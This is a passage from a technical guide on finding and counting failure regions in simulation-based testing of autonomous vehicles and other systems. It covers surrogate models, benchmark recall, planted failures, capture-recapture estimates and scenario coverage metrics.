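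Several methods fit separate models on either side of a jump. *Gaussian Process Model for Estimating Piecewise Continuous Regression Functions* (2021) describes earlier work that divided the space into cells or used a tree of splits, with a Gaussian process in each part. Flowers and colleagues sort the runs into two groups by outcome. They then train a classifier to predict the group at any point, and give its prediction to local Gaussian processes as an extra input. On a sine wave with jumps, the fit was nearly perfect, though uncertainty was greater near the jumps. *Mind the Jumps* (2025) instead allows a limited number of runs in a local model to have an offset, so that runs from across a jump distort the prediction less.

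These methods need runs on both sides of the jump. In the battery example, all eleven runs have similar margins, so there are no separate groups to find. A classifier trained on the verdicts would predict success everywhere, and so would a tree. Piecewise models therefore help map a switch that the search has already hit, but they require more fitting and leave fewer runs for each part of the model.

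### Using information from inside the software

Logging the mode would have exposed the battery fault with two extra runs. The vehicle turns for home in the run at 0.4 and continues its survey in the run at 0.5, so the software must switch modes somewhere between them. A search for that switch would try 0.45, the upper edge of the failing band, and then 0.425, which is inside it.

This approach requires access to the logs. Many mode changes are harmless, so the search will use runs on boundaries where nothing goes wrong. It can also miss a mode that the vehicle enters and leaves between two neighbouring runs.

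Treating each sequence of modes as a target is more thorough, but the number of runs needed grows quickly. If any of six modes can follow any other, there are 30 possible transitions but 3,750 sequences of five modes. The software rules out many of these sequences, but the take-off fault depended on the delay as well as the modes, so one run per sequence may not be enough.

Testers who can read the code can run scenarios just below, at and just above each of its thresholds and timer settings. In the battery example, they would test remaining ranges around 4.2 and 4.5 kilometres. In the running example with eight parameters, suppose the edges of region A and pocket B appear in the code as thresholds. These thresholds divide x1 into at most four intervals, x2 into two, and x5, x6 and x7 into at most three each. Testing every combination of intervals once takes at most 216 runs and is certain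 to hit both A and B, whereas uniform sampling needs 29,956 runs for a 95% chance of hitting B.

Each additional parameter with a threshold multiplies the number of combinations. Thresholds often apply to internal estimates, so the tester has to find scenarios that produce the right values. A neural network has no list of thresholds for the tester to read. Testing at threshold values differs from code coverage, which records whether a run executed a branch but not how close it came to the threshold.

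### When a smooth surrogate is the better choice

A smooth model is still useful where the quantity it predicts is smooth. *Surrogate Active Subspaces for Jump-Discontinuous Functions* (2023) compared kernels on two smooth and two discontinuous functions. Smoother kernels better identified the direction in which the smooth functions varied, while rougher kernels did better on the discontinuous functions.

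Smooth models of a margin can also guide a search before it has found any failures. *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026) notes that the U ratio still works when the training data contain no unstable cases, because it uses continuous stability margins instead of class labels.

For the Patriot, a classifier trained on runs of up to 8 hours would have had only successes in its training data. A straight line through the range-gate shifts at 1 and 8 hours reaches the tracking limit of 137 metres at about 20 hours. Army officials had the Israeli measurement at 8 hours but, according to GAO, did not use it to calculate how long the system could run before becoming ineffective.

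## Testing the search method on problems with known failure regions

Failure-region recall is the share of failure regions that a search finds. In the running example, a search that hits region A and misses pocket B has a recall of 50%. The tester cannot calculate recall for a real vehicle because nobody knows how many failure regions exist.

To measure the search method's recall, the tester needs a problem whose failure regions are already known. This can be a mathematical function with failures at known places, a real system small enough to run in every scenario, or the tester's own simulator with planted failures. The measured recall applies to the real vehicle only to the extent that the vehicle's failure regions resemble those in the test problem.

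### RAPT on artificial functions

Mullins built three functions with known boundaries to test RAPT. Custom2D has two inputs and a continuous output with peaks, valleys, plateaus and cliffs. Plates2D has two inputs and Plates3D has three, and each returns one of five categories with sharp boundaries between them.

He scored each search on precision, the share of runs close to a boundary, and coverage, the share of the boundary close to a run. He compared RAPT's two searches with a space-filling Sobol design and with LOLA-Voronoi, an established adaptive method. The table gives the results for Plates3D after 3,000 runs.

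| Method | Precision | Boundary coverage | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol design | 3.46% | 1.31% | 0.2 |
| LOLA-Voronoi | 4.22% | 1.53% | 246 |
| RAPT, Gaussian process | 7.43% | 2.64% | 33 |
| RAPT, nearest neighbours | 12.17% | 4.65% | 2 |

The nearest-neighbour search covered about three and a half times as much of the boundary as the Sobol design, but still less than 5% of it. It took more than 10,000 runs to cover 90%, and by then the other methods had covered about half as much. LOLA-Voronoi, which alternated between sampling steep areas and spreading out, did poorly. Mullins attributes this to the method's original purpose of making a model accurate over the whole space.

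The comparison between methods is more reliable than the percentages. After 3,000 runs, the roughly 365 near the boundary had covered 4.65% of it. At that rate, covering 90% would take about 7,000 such runs, far more than 12% of the total. Mullins may therefore have used a looser definition of "close" for the later figure. His results for Custom2D and Plates2D are also nearly identical, although the functions are very different, which suggests a copying error.

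A search can have high boundary coverage but low recall. In the running example, region A has two faces inside the scenario space, each with an area of 0.2. If pocket B's bands all lie inside their parameters' ranges, it has eight faces, each with an area of 0.001. B then accounts for only 2% of the boundary. A search that covered A's edge completely and missed B would score 98% for coverage and 50% for recall.

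Mullins also combined four two-input functions into a problem with eight inputs and four outputs. The nearest-neighbour search became much less precise and covered less of the boundaries as it targeted more outputs at once. Sensitivity scaling, which had also helped with irrelevant inputs, limited both declines.

Another of his test functions has 12 scores arranged in a three-level tree. The top-level scores divide the space into four types of outcome, and the bottom-level scores divide it into 27. A search guided only by the top-level scores sampled the main boundaries densely and the finer ones sparsely. A tester should therefore measure recall with the same scores that will guide the real search.

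### Adding random noise

Mullins and colleagues tested the search on scenarios whose outcome can vary between runs. They blurred the boundaries of Plates2D so that a run on a boundary had a 50% chance of returning the wrong category and runs farther away had a lower chance. The nearest-neighbour search still found the right areas when the blur was narrow. When the blur's standard deviation reached 0.35, over a third of each input's range, the search spread its runs as evenly as the Sobol design did.

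In the article, a run counts as close to a boundary if it is within 0.01 of it, but Mullins's dissertation gives this distance as 0.1 for the same experiment. The percentages are therefore hard to compare with results from other studies.

In a harder test, every run had the same chance of returning the wrong category, regardless of its location. Precision and coverage fell steeply as this chance rose from 0 to 10%, though the adaptive search remained better than the Sobol design. The search treats a stray failure among passing runs as the edge of a new pocket and places more runs there. Repeating the scenario helps distinguish a false failure from a real pocket. With an error rate of 10%, a scenario that should pass has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing three repeats in a row.

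### The 18-parameter underwater study

Mullins could not calculate precision, coverage or recall for his 18-parameter underwater study because nobody knew where the boundaries were. He collected about 850,000 valid runs with the Sobol design and 883,000 with the adaptive search. He compared the types of boundary each method sampled and the distance between neighbouring runs on opposite sides of a boundary. For each type of boundary, that distance was 4% to 8% shorter with the adaptive search. A shorter distance gives a more precise location for a boundary the search has found, but it does not measure recall.

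The developers had also deliberately made the vehicle drive poorly, so that each of the four outcomes would be reasonably common. This gave the search many boundaries to find. Better software may fail only in small, isolated regions, and the study provides little evidence about how well the search finds those.

In November 2017, the team took five pairs of scenarios from a related study with 13 parameters and ran them on a real vehicle. They saw all the behaviours they were looking for, although two pairs required a lower starting battery charge than the simulation had predicted. The trials confirmed boundaries the search had found but could not reveal any it had missed.

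### Reliability benchmarks with several failure regions

Structural engineers use test functions with known failure regions to check methods for estimating very small failure probabilities. Subset simulation, a popular method, draws random inputs, keeps those with the smallest safety margins, generates new inputs around them, and repeats this until enough inputs fail. If the inputs it keeps all lie in one direction, it can miss the other failure regions.

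Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, tried the method on a function with four equally likely failure regions. In 50 runs, it found one region once, two regions 11 times, three 29 times and all four 9 times. The average recall was 73%, but only 18% of the runs found all four regions. A tester who plans to rely on a single search needs both figures.

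In another of Breitung's examples, the system fails if one input exceeds 4 or the other exceeds 5. Both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, so the first event is about 110 times as likely as the second. But near the centre, the margin falls faster towards the rarer failure, and the method moves in that direction. In *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022), 77 of 100 runs on this function never reached the neighbourhood of the most probable failure. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) tested a different method on the same function, and most runs initially overestimated the system's reliability.

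The two failing areas in this example overlap where both inputs are large, so they form a single connected failure region. A search that finds only the rarer failure would have a recall of 100%, even though it missed almost all of the failure probability. When a benchmark has several failure branches, the tester should check whether they are connected and, if they are, score each branch separately.

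Breitung also showed that changing the formula for the margin can change the result even when the failing inputs stay the same. With a simple linear margin, subset simulation correctly estimated a failure probability of about 3 in 100,000. When he replaced part of the formula with a curve that crossed zero at the same place, the estimate fell to about 3 in 10 million. A tester should therefore use the same kind of margin in the benchmark as in the real search.

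A search method can estimate the failure probability accurately and still miss failure regions. In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) ran two methods 10,000 times each on a function with four equally likely failure regions. In a typical run, standard subset simulation missed at least one region. The directional version, which divides the space into wedges around the centre and keeps samples in each, reached all four. Yet with 1,000 samples per stage, the standard method's average estimate was 1.44 in a million and the directional method's was 1.69, compared with a true value of 1.33. A benchmark that scored only the probability estimate would therefore favour the standard method.

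On Breitung's function with two unequal failure regions, the directional method was much more accurate than the standard method when its wedges separated the two regions, but no better when the wedges were badly placed. A default division of the input space by the sign of each input gives four wedges for two inputs but 256 for eight, and each wedge needs enough samples of its own.

### Running every scenario of a small system

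*TESTNAV*, published in August 2026, obtained exact answers by making a real problem small enough to test exhaustively. It applied four types of corruption, such as blur and noise, to the inputs of AI models at six levels each, giving 1,296 combinations. The tests covered an image classifier, a model that recognises paraphrases, and a code generator on two sets of programming tasks. Running every combination revealed the complete Pareto front, which contained 12 to 30 combinations depending on the task and the measure of similarity to the original input.

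The Pareto search had to try between 35.8% and 89.3% of the combinations to find the whole front. Trying them in random order would take 92% to 97% on average. The Pareto search had the highest average recall over the whole search in three of eight comparisons, and a greedy search or a simpler genetic algorithm had the highest in the other five.

These figures are probably too high for a new problem, because *TESTNAV* compared 64 settings of the search on the same four benchmarks and kept the one that most often recovered the full front. A tester should choose the settings on one set of problems and measure recall on another. The figures also describe recall of the Pareto front, which can leave out entire failure regions.

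To do the same with a vehicle, a tester could fix all but four parameters and run every combination of ten values for each, which takes 10,000 runs. In the running example, a grid over x1, x5, x6 and x7 with values 0.1 apart puts only one run in pocket B. If each of B's bands were half as wide, a randomly placed grid would hit it 1 time in 16. Even a full grid can therefore miss small pockets, as can the reference grids used to calculate Coverage Inverted Distance.

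### What falsification contests score

A falsification tool searches for an input that makes a system violate a requirement. Benchmarks from ARCH-COMP, an international competition that includes such tools, are widely used to compare them. The competition results show how reliably and quickly a tool finds a first violation, but not how many separate failure regions it finds.

ATHENA, which has taken part in three editions, illustrates the difference. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Domain Knowledge* (Formica, Lawford and Menghi, 2025) describes it as returning either one test that reveals a failure or a message that it found none. A related tool, HECATE, found a failure in 85% of the benchmarks in one evaluation. That success rate is measured across systems, and recall within each system could be much lower. In the running example, a tool that always found A and then stopped would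 succeed every time but have a recall of 50%.

### Planting failures in the tester's own simulator

Planted failures let a tester measure recall on the actual vehicle simulation with all its parameters.

1. The tester draws random pockets, choosing for each one which parameters it depends on, how wide it is and where it lies. Pockets that overlap known failures or invalid scenarios are unsuitable.
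2. The tester adds a rule between the simulator and the search program. If a scenario lies in a planted pocket, the rule changes the verdict to failure and the margin to a negative value. For some pockets, it also lowers the margin gradually in the surrounding area.
3. The search runs with the same settings and number of runs as in the real test. The engineers who configure it do not know where the pockets are.
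4. The tester counts a pocket as found if at least one run landed in it, and keeps planted failures apart from the vehicle's native ones.

Suppose the search finds 14 of 20 planted failure regions. Its estimated recall is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. If it also finds 7 native failure regions, the estimated total of native regions is 7/0.70 = 10, so about three remain undiscovered. The uncertainty in recall alone puts that total between about 8 and 15. Chance also affects which native regions the search finds, which adds further uncertainty.

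If the search finds no native regions, the estimated total is zero whatever the recall. With a recall of 70%, the search has a 30% chance of missing a single native region and, if misses are independent, a 2.7% chance of missing all three if there are three. Finding none is therefore evidence against several native regions but only weak evidence against one.

The interval also assumes that the search hits or misses each planted pocket independently. A search in lock-in can miss many pockets in the same run, so the tester should repeat the search with new pockets and a different random starting point.

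For pockets with abrupt edges, the tester can estimate recall without any new runs. Until the search hits such a pocket, it gets the same results as if the pocket did not exist, so it chooses the same scenarios. After the search, the tester can therefore draw thousands of random pockets and estimate recall as the fraction that contain at least one completed run. Pockets that change the margin around them still require a new search, because that change can lead the search toward them before the first hit.

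### How closely planted pockets must resemble native ones

The estimate of ten native regions assumes that the search finds native regions as easily as planted ones. In the lock-in example, the search made 500 uniform runs and then 9,500 along the edge of region A. If those later runs still spread evenly over x3 to x8, the search would have a 63% chance of hitting a pocket the size of B that depended on four of those six parameters. For a pocket that requires x1 below 0.7, as B does, the chance is only 5%. A tester who planted pockets only in x3 to x8 would therefore greatly overestimate the chance of finding B.

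Planted failure regions should cover different combinations of parameters, including those the search treats as most important. They should also include boxes, narrow strips and regions with both abrupt and gradual edges. Putting corrected faults back into the software produces more realistic failures, but earlier tests found those faults, so they may be easier to find than the ones that remain.

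### Plotting recall against pocket size and dimension

A single recall figure depends on the mix of pockets the tester chose to plant. A plot of recall against pocket width, with one curve for each number of parameters, shows where the search stops being reliable. Each point should have a confidence interval. The tester should also plot the recall expected from uniform sampling, given here for 10,000 runs.

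| Parameters the pocket depends on | Width 0.05 | Width 0.1 | Width 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 71% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 10% | 96% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 1% | 47% |

If an adaptive search finds only 20% of the pockets that are 0.1 wide in four parameters, it finds fewer of them than uniform sampling would, however many failures it reports. If it finds 90%, choosing scenarios adaptively helps find pockets of that kind.

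Each point on the plot requires many planted pockets. With 100 pockets and a recall of 70%, the 95% interval is still about ±9 percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95% for one pocket size and number of parameters, the search would have to find every one of 59 independently tested pockets.

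## Reserving runs for exploration and comparing independent searches

Planted failures can show that a search method tends to miss certain pockets. On the real vehicle, the tester can guard against this by reserving some runs for uniform sampling, which lock-in cannot affect. Comparing the first search's results with those of a second search, built differently, helps the tester estimate how many regions the first one missed.

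### How many runs to reserve

The table shows ways to split 10,000 runs between adaptive search and uniform sampling in the running example. It assumes that every adaptive run lands within 0.01 of region A's edge, as about 0.8% of uniform runs do. With eight parameters, that edge is a seven-dimensional surface, and the last column compares the spacing between neighbouring runs along it.

| Uniform runs | Adaptive runs | Chance that a uniform run hits pocket B | Runs within 0.01 of A's edge | Spacing along the edge |
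|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9,500 | 5% | 9,504 | baseline |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 18% | 8,016 | 2% wider |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 39% | 5,040 | 9% wider |
| 10,000 | 0 | 63% | 80 | 98% wider |

Moving 4,500 runs from A's edge to uniform sampling makes a hit on B almost eight times as likely. This loses little detail along the edge, because halving the spacing between runs on a seven-dimensional surface takes 128 times as many runs. The loss is larger if the tester already knows that A depends only on x1 and x2. The edge is then a line 0.4 long, and the average gap between runs along it doubles from 0.00004 to 0.00008, which is still finer than most tests need.

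Adaptive runs are more useful when the safety margin shrinks gradually near a pocket, because the search can follow the decline. If the margin starts to shrink 0.1 outside B's bands, 500 uniform runs have a 98% chance of placing at least one run in the affected zone, and a search guided by the margin may reach B from there. The tester doesn't know in advance whether the vehicle's pockets have gradual or abrupt edges, so using the whole budget on either adaptive or uniform runs is risky.

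A tester can split the budget as follows.

1. Choose the smallest region that the search must find, and use the hitting formula to calculate how many uniform runs that takes.
2. If the budget is too small, calculate the chance that an affordable number of uniform runs gives, and state that lower figure in the claim.
3. Draw the reserved scenarios in advance from the full range of every parameter, including those the search ignores, and save the list so that the search program cannot replace any of them.
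4. Run them before the adaptive search starts. The order doesn't change the chance of a hit, but an early hit leaves runs for mapping the new region.
5. Give the results to the surrogate model and start the adaptive search. If new batches no longer change the map of known boundaries, spend the remaining runs on fresh uniform scenarios.

The number of uniform runs matters more than their share of the budget. The first random batch in Mullins's largest study was 1% of a million runs, but those 10,000 runs had a 63% chance of hitting a pocket the size of B. A fixed random sample to bound what remains after the search takes additional runs.

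### Restarts

A restart abandons the current search and begins again from new random runs. In the running example, four searches that each start with 500 uniform runs together have an 18% chance of hitting B in those initial runs, the same as one search that starts with 2,000. So for pockets with abrupt edges, restarting is just another way to add uniform runs.

Independent runs help more when chance decides which of several failure regions a search follows. In Breitung's test with four equally likely failure regions, a run of subset simulation missed any given region 27% of the time on average. Three independent runs would all miss it only 2% of the time. On his function with two failure regions of unequal probability, 77 of 100 runs never came near the more probable one. At that rate, it takes 12 runs to have a 95% chance that at least one comes near it.

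A search restarted from recorded failures may find the same ones again. Xu and colleagues tested this on DonkeyCar, a simulated self-driving task, with a surrogate that predicted failures accurately. A genetic search produced 36.8 failures on average, of which 33.0 were exact copies of recorded ones. Its failures covered 1.1 clusters of behaviour, compared with 4.8 when the program only ranked candidates by predicted risk.

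### Penalties and novelty terms

A penalty lowers the score of candidates close to known failures. Its radius is hard to choose in many dimensions. With eight parameters, a ball of radius 0.2 fills about 1 part in 100,000 of the space, so the search would need at least 3,800 failures in region A before penalties covered it. If the program measures distance only in x1 and x2, a circle of radius 0.15 around one central failure covers all of A, but the penalty also lowers the scores of candidates in any other pocket with similar values of x1 and x2.

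A novelty term instead rewards distance from earlier scenarios, whether they passed or failed. The program should add this term to the rest of the score, rather than multiply by it as RAPT does with distance, so that the term still works where all neighbouring runs passed.

In the parking and digit studies by Sorokin and colleagues, the diversity measures that narrowed the gap to random search combined a novelty term with random replacements, so the results don't show which of the two helped. The program stored a scenario for later comparison only if it was far enough from those already stored. The researchers set this minimum distance using the distances between known failures, which a tester doesn't have at the start of a search.

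Another approach is to search for variety before searching for failures. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) describes a two-stage search that works from conflicts between road users towards collisions. This search found an average of 11 types of collision per run, while an established tool, AV-Fuzzer, found 5. A third tool, MOSAT, found new types quickly at first but found few new ones after the common types. The total number of collision types is unknown, so these counts don't show how many types each search missed.

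### Archives and quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of severe failures that differ from one another. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive divided into cells.

1. The tester chooses a few features of a run, such as the vehicle's speed at its closest approach to an obstacle, and divides their ranges into cells.
2. The program runs some random scenarios and stores the one with the worst outcome in each cell.
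3. It picks a stored scenario, changes it slightly and runs the new version.
4. It stores the new scenario if the cell is empty or holds a scenario with a milder outcome, then returns to step 3.

A severe failure in one cell cannot displace a milder one in another, so the program keeps producing variants of both. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) applies this kind of search to walking robots and mentions CaDRE, which generates dangerous driving scenarios in a similar way.

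Random sampling is again competitive. Feldt and Poulding (2017), in *Searching for test data with feature diversity*, generated arithmetic expressions that varied in length and number of digits, a space of 1,152 cells. They compared ten methods, running most of them 25 times. Hill climbing towards sparsely filled cells did well, but repeatedly drawing new random settings for the generator reached similar coverage. Even a long hill-climbing run filled only 651 of the cells, partly because some combinations are impossible, such as more digits than characters.

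A nearly full archive can still lack the worst failure. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, searched for weaknesses in models that grade the steps of a language model's reasoning. They also tested their search on an artificial problem with 576 cells of known severity. After 2,000 evaluations, the archive covered 96% of the cells, but the worst uncovered cell was 62% as severe as the worst cell overall. They proved that the share of cells covered can never, by itself, give an upper limit on the severity of the rest. Such a limit requires a Lipschitz constant and a maximum distance from any possible case to the nearest tested one.

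Suppose the archive in the running example has ten bins for each of x1, x5, x6 and x7. If B's bands line up with the bins, B occupies exactly one of the 10,000 cells, so an archive with 99.99% of its cells filled can still miss it. If the tester uses x1 and x2 as features instead, all 100 cells can be filled without a single run in B.

### Using a cheaper system to guide the search

A simulator that takes little compute or an older version of the vehicle can serve as a proxy for the target system. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined a proxy with a coverage objective in a program that works in rounds.

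1. It selects candidates far from the clusters of scenarios already tested on the target, or between those clusters.
2. It predicts the target's risk for these candidates and keeps those above a threshold.
3. It groups the remaining candidates by similarity and tests the one nearest the centre of each group on the target.
4. It retrains the surrogate model on the new results.

The prediction in step 2 averages over scenarios near the candidate:

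risk = mean of (r − βs) + β × mean of s′

Here r is the surrogate's prediction for the target, s is the proxy's result in the same scenarios, and s′ is the proxy's result in additional nearby scenarios. The factor β is large where the proxy and target vary together and zero where they are unrelated.

The tests covered a robot arm, a four-legged robot, motion planning for cars and vehicle detection in images. Parashar and colleagues report that their method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other active-learning methods. The advantage was smaller in the motion-planning task, where 32% of the method's tests failed, compared with at most 23% for random sampling. The experiments were small, with 170 target tests for motion planning and 30 for the four-legged robot.

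On the image-detection task they removed parts of the method in turn. Coverage here means the average squared distance between the failures found.

| Version | Share of tests that failed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage objective only | 11% | 0.91 |
| Full method | 24% | 0.78 |
| No coverage objective, but varied batches | 30% | 0.60 |
| Neither | 32% | 0.48 |

A tester who judged these versions by the number of failures would choose the last one, whose failures were the most alike. In motion-planning trials with 100 tests, increasing the size of the random starting set from 5 to 50 nearly doubled coverage, from 0.58 to 1.10, without reducing the number of failures.

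The proxy contributed little in motion planning, where it replayed recorded drives and its results correlated only weakly with the target's. Without it, the share of failing tests rose slightly, from 32% to 35%, and coverage fell from 0.98 to 0.95. In image detection, where the proxy correlated better with the target, the method found more failures with the proxy than without it.

A proxy can also hide a region completely. Suppose the proxy in the running example does not model the second vessel. Every scenario in pocket B then passes in the proxy, and the surrogate also predicts a pass there until a test on the target lands in B. Step 2 discards these candidates even though step 1 selected them as unexplored. The method did find cases where the robot arm succeeded in the proxy and failed on the target, but that does not show how many such cases it missed. The tester should therefore run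 the reserved uniform scenarios on the target, whatever the proxy predicts.

If the target is itself a detailed simulator, running part of the search in a simpler simulator can allow more exploration. *SimFusion* (2026) found failures this way up to three times as fast as by searching in the detailed simulator alone.

### Estimating the total from two searches

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two samples. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) notes that software inspectors have used it to estimate the number of bugs in a program. The same calculation can estimate the number of failure regions.

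Suppose search 1 finds 12 regions, search 2 finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The tester then knows of 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 regions. Let N be the unknown total. If search 2 is equally likely to find a region whether or not search 1 found it, search 1's regions should make up the same share of search 2's list as of the total:

8/10 = 12/N, so N = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) sorts such data into defects that only the first inspector found, only the second found, or both found. Here those counts are 4, 2 and 8, so the estimated number that both searches missed is 4 × 2 / 8 = 1.

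The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. It rises to 17 with 7 regions in common instead of 8, and falls to 13 with 9. The tester therefore has to match regions carefully, for instance by running scenarios between two failures to see whether the vehicle fails in all of them. A single passing run on the straight line between two failures does not prove that they belong to separate regions, because a connected region can bend.

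The estimate is too low if both searches find the same regions easy. Suppose there are 30 regions. Each search has a 90% chance of finding any of 10 large ones and a 10% chance of finding any of 20 small ones. Each then finds 11 on average, with 8.3 in common, which gives an estimate of 11 × 11 / 8.3 = 14.6, less than half the true total. In general, if both searches find region i with probability p_i, the estimate is roughly

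N × (mean of p_i)² / (mean of p_i²)

This is at most N, and it equals N only when all regions are equally easy to find. Regions that neither search can reach do not affect the estimate. In the running example, two searches that both find A and miss B give an estimate of 1 × 1 / 1 = 1 region.

The opposite error occurs if search 2 is designed to avoid the failures that search 1 found, because the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. A search that is penalized near another search's failures therefore can't be used as the second sample.

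### Why separate work produces the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program decided whether radar data should trigger a missile interceptor. Each had to pass 200 random tests before the main experiment, which ran all of them on a million random tests.

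Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision.

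Programs from both universities failed on the same inputs, so different backgrounds did not prevent shared failures. In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that cause such failures.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Among 48 accepted programs, two or more failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with an expected 115. Many programs contained the same geometric mistake, even when different agents had written them in different languages. Diversity still helped, as single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three using majority vote failed 131 times.

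These experiments concern programs that solve a problem, not searches for failures in a program. They still give a tester good reason not to assume that two searches are independent just because different people or AI agents built them.

### Making the second search different

The second search should differ in the choices that could have caused the first to miss a region. A new random seed changes only the starting runs.

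| Choice | Possible change in search 2 | Failures it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model | Use a model that allows jumps, or none | Pockets where a smooth model predicts a pass |
| Objective | Look for small margins or mode changes instead of mixed verdicts | Regions with no known failures nearby |
| Parameterisation | Describe obstacles relative to the vehicle instead of on a map | Failures that are hard to reach in the first set of coordinates |
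| Starting runs | Draw new random scenarios and leave out old failures | Regions that the first batch missed by chance |
| Team | Have other engineers choose ranges and settings without seeing the first results | Regions that the first team's settings excluded |

The choice of parameters can greatly affect how many failure patterns a search finds. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, tested a surgical robot that withdraws a needle from an eye. When they described the needle tip's starting position by x, y and z coordinates, they found 943 failures, all of one pattern. When they used two angles and the insertion depth, they found 624 failures in six patterns. Varying more conditions can also help. *Dynasto* found about 22% more failure clusters when it searched over the starting conditions of a driving scenario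 as well as the other vehicle's behaviour.

Even very different searches usually share a simulator, parameter list and pass/fail rule. None of them can find failures that depend on an effect the simulator leaves out. If two teams had tested the Patriot without varying the hours since its last restart, both would have missed the clock fault. A rule that counts only collisions doesn't flag a vehicle that enters a forbidden area without hitting anything. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes searching with several simulators, which removes the blind spot caused by sharing one. The parameter list and pass/fail rule still need human review.

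### When the searches disagree

Testers should not use majority voting across searches to decide whether a failure region is real, because one reproducible failure is enough to establish a region, even if only one search reports it.

1. Rerun the failing scenario several times on the current software, with the same simulator settings and pass/fail rule for both searches. If the result differs between the two set-ups, find the cause before comparing the lists any further.
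2. If the failure recurs, add the region to the list of known failures, even if the other search ran many passing scenarios nearby.
3. Check the other search's log to see why it missed the region. It may have fixed a parameter, sampled too sparsely or given every candidate there a score of zero.
4. Correct that cause and repeat the search from new starting runs, without giving it the known failures. Spend some of the reserved uniform runs on the parameter ranges that the search had neglected, and count those runs separately, because the hitting formula for the whole space no longer applies to them.
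5. Match the lists again and treat the new capture-recapture estimate as a probable minimum. If it exceeds the number of known regions, keep searching or report the difference as regions probably still missing. If the lists agree completely, report only that the two searches agree, and name the simulator, parameters and pass/fail rule they had in common.

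## Measuring scenario coverage and the diversity of failures found

Two searches can produce the same results because both left the same part of the scenario space untested. A tester can check for this by measuring scenario coverage, which describes where the runs lie in that space, regardless of their outcomes. Failure diversity describes how much the failures found differ from one another. A search can cover the space evenly and find only one failure, or it can find a thousand varied-looking failures in one corner of the space.

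*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, notes that testers can measure how thoroughly they explored the scenario space but can hardly measure directly what share of the critical scenarios they found. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) rejects the number of failures as a coverage metric because nobody knows the total. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) interviewed practitioners at several companies that test automated driving, and they reported no established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient.

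### Bins and combinations of parameters

The simplest coverage measure divides each parameter's range into bins. A t-way combination is a choice of one bin for each of t parameters, and t-way coverage is the share of all such combinations that contain at least one run.

With ten bins for each of the eight parameters in the running example, there are 28 pairs of parameters and 100 combinations for each pair. Full pairwise coverage therefore takes at least 100 runs, and a well-designed suite of 200 can achieve it. Those 200 runs have about a 2% chance of hitting pocket B, because the vehicle fails there only if four parameters have the right values at once. The same suite covers at most 20% of the three-way combinations and at most 2% of the four-way ones, so a coverage percentage means little unless the tester also states t, the number of parameters in each combination.

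Full four-way coverage takes at least 10,000 runs. If B's bands line up with the bins, at least one of those runs will hit B. If the bands of x5, x6 and x7 each lie half in one bin and half in the next, B fills one eighth of each of eight bin combinations. With one randomly placed run in each combination, the chance of a hit is 66%, barely higher than the 63% for 10,000 uniformly random runs.

Uniformly sampled runs also cover every combination eventually. Based on the summed chances of missing each one, a 95% chance of full coverage takes about 1,100 runs for pairwise combinations and about 165,000 for four-way combinations.

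Pairwise coverage would not reveal the lock-in described earlier, where a search made 500 uniform runs and then 9,500 along the edge of region A. The first 500 runs alone cover about 99% of the pairwise combinations. Four-way coverage does reveal the lock-in, because only about 350 of the runs have x1 below 0.7, and they cover at most 5% of the 7,000 combinations of x1, x5, x6 and x7 in that range.

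Even a covered combination can contain an undiscovered failure. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, point out that counting bins this way assumes the software behaves the same, correctly or not, in every situation in a bin. Real software may not be that consistent. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that coverage criteria require that an autopilot able to complete a manoeuvre from the start can also complete it from any point along the way. They tested eight open autopilots for this and a related kind of consistency, and most fell short.

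Hawkins and Alexander also tested whether filling bins helps to find faults. They sorted random road maps by three distances, such as the distance from the car's start to its target, each divided into six levels. One generator simulated a map only if it had not already simulated one with the same combination of levels, and it filled about 80% of the 216 combinations. A purely random generator with the same computing time filled 36%. The two generators were about equally good at revealing seven faults planted in the car's software. However, Hawkins and Alexander had picked those faults because they were easy to trigger, so the result provides little evidence about rare failures.

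### Dispersion and discrepancy

Dispersion is the volume of the largest box that contains no run, counting only boxes with sides parallel to the parameter axes. It needs no bins. Pocket B is a box with sides parallel to the axes and a volume of 0.0001, so any set of runs with a dispersion below 0.0001 must include at least one run in B.

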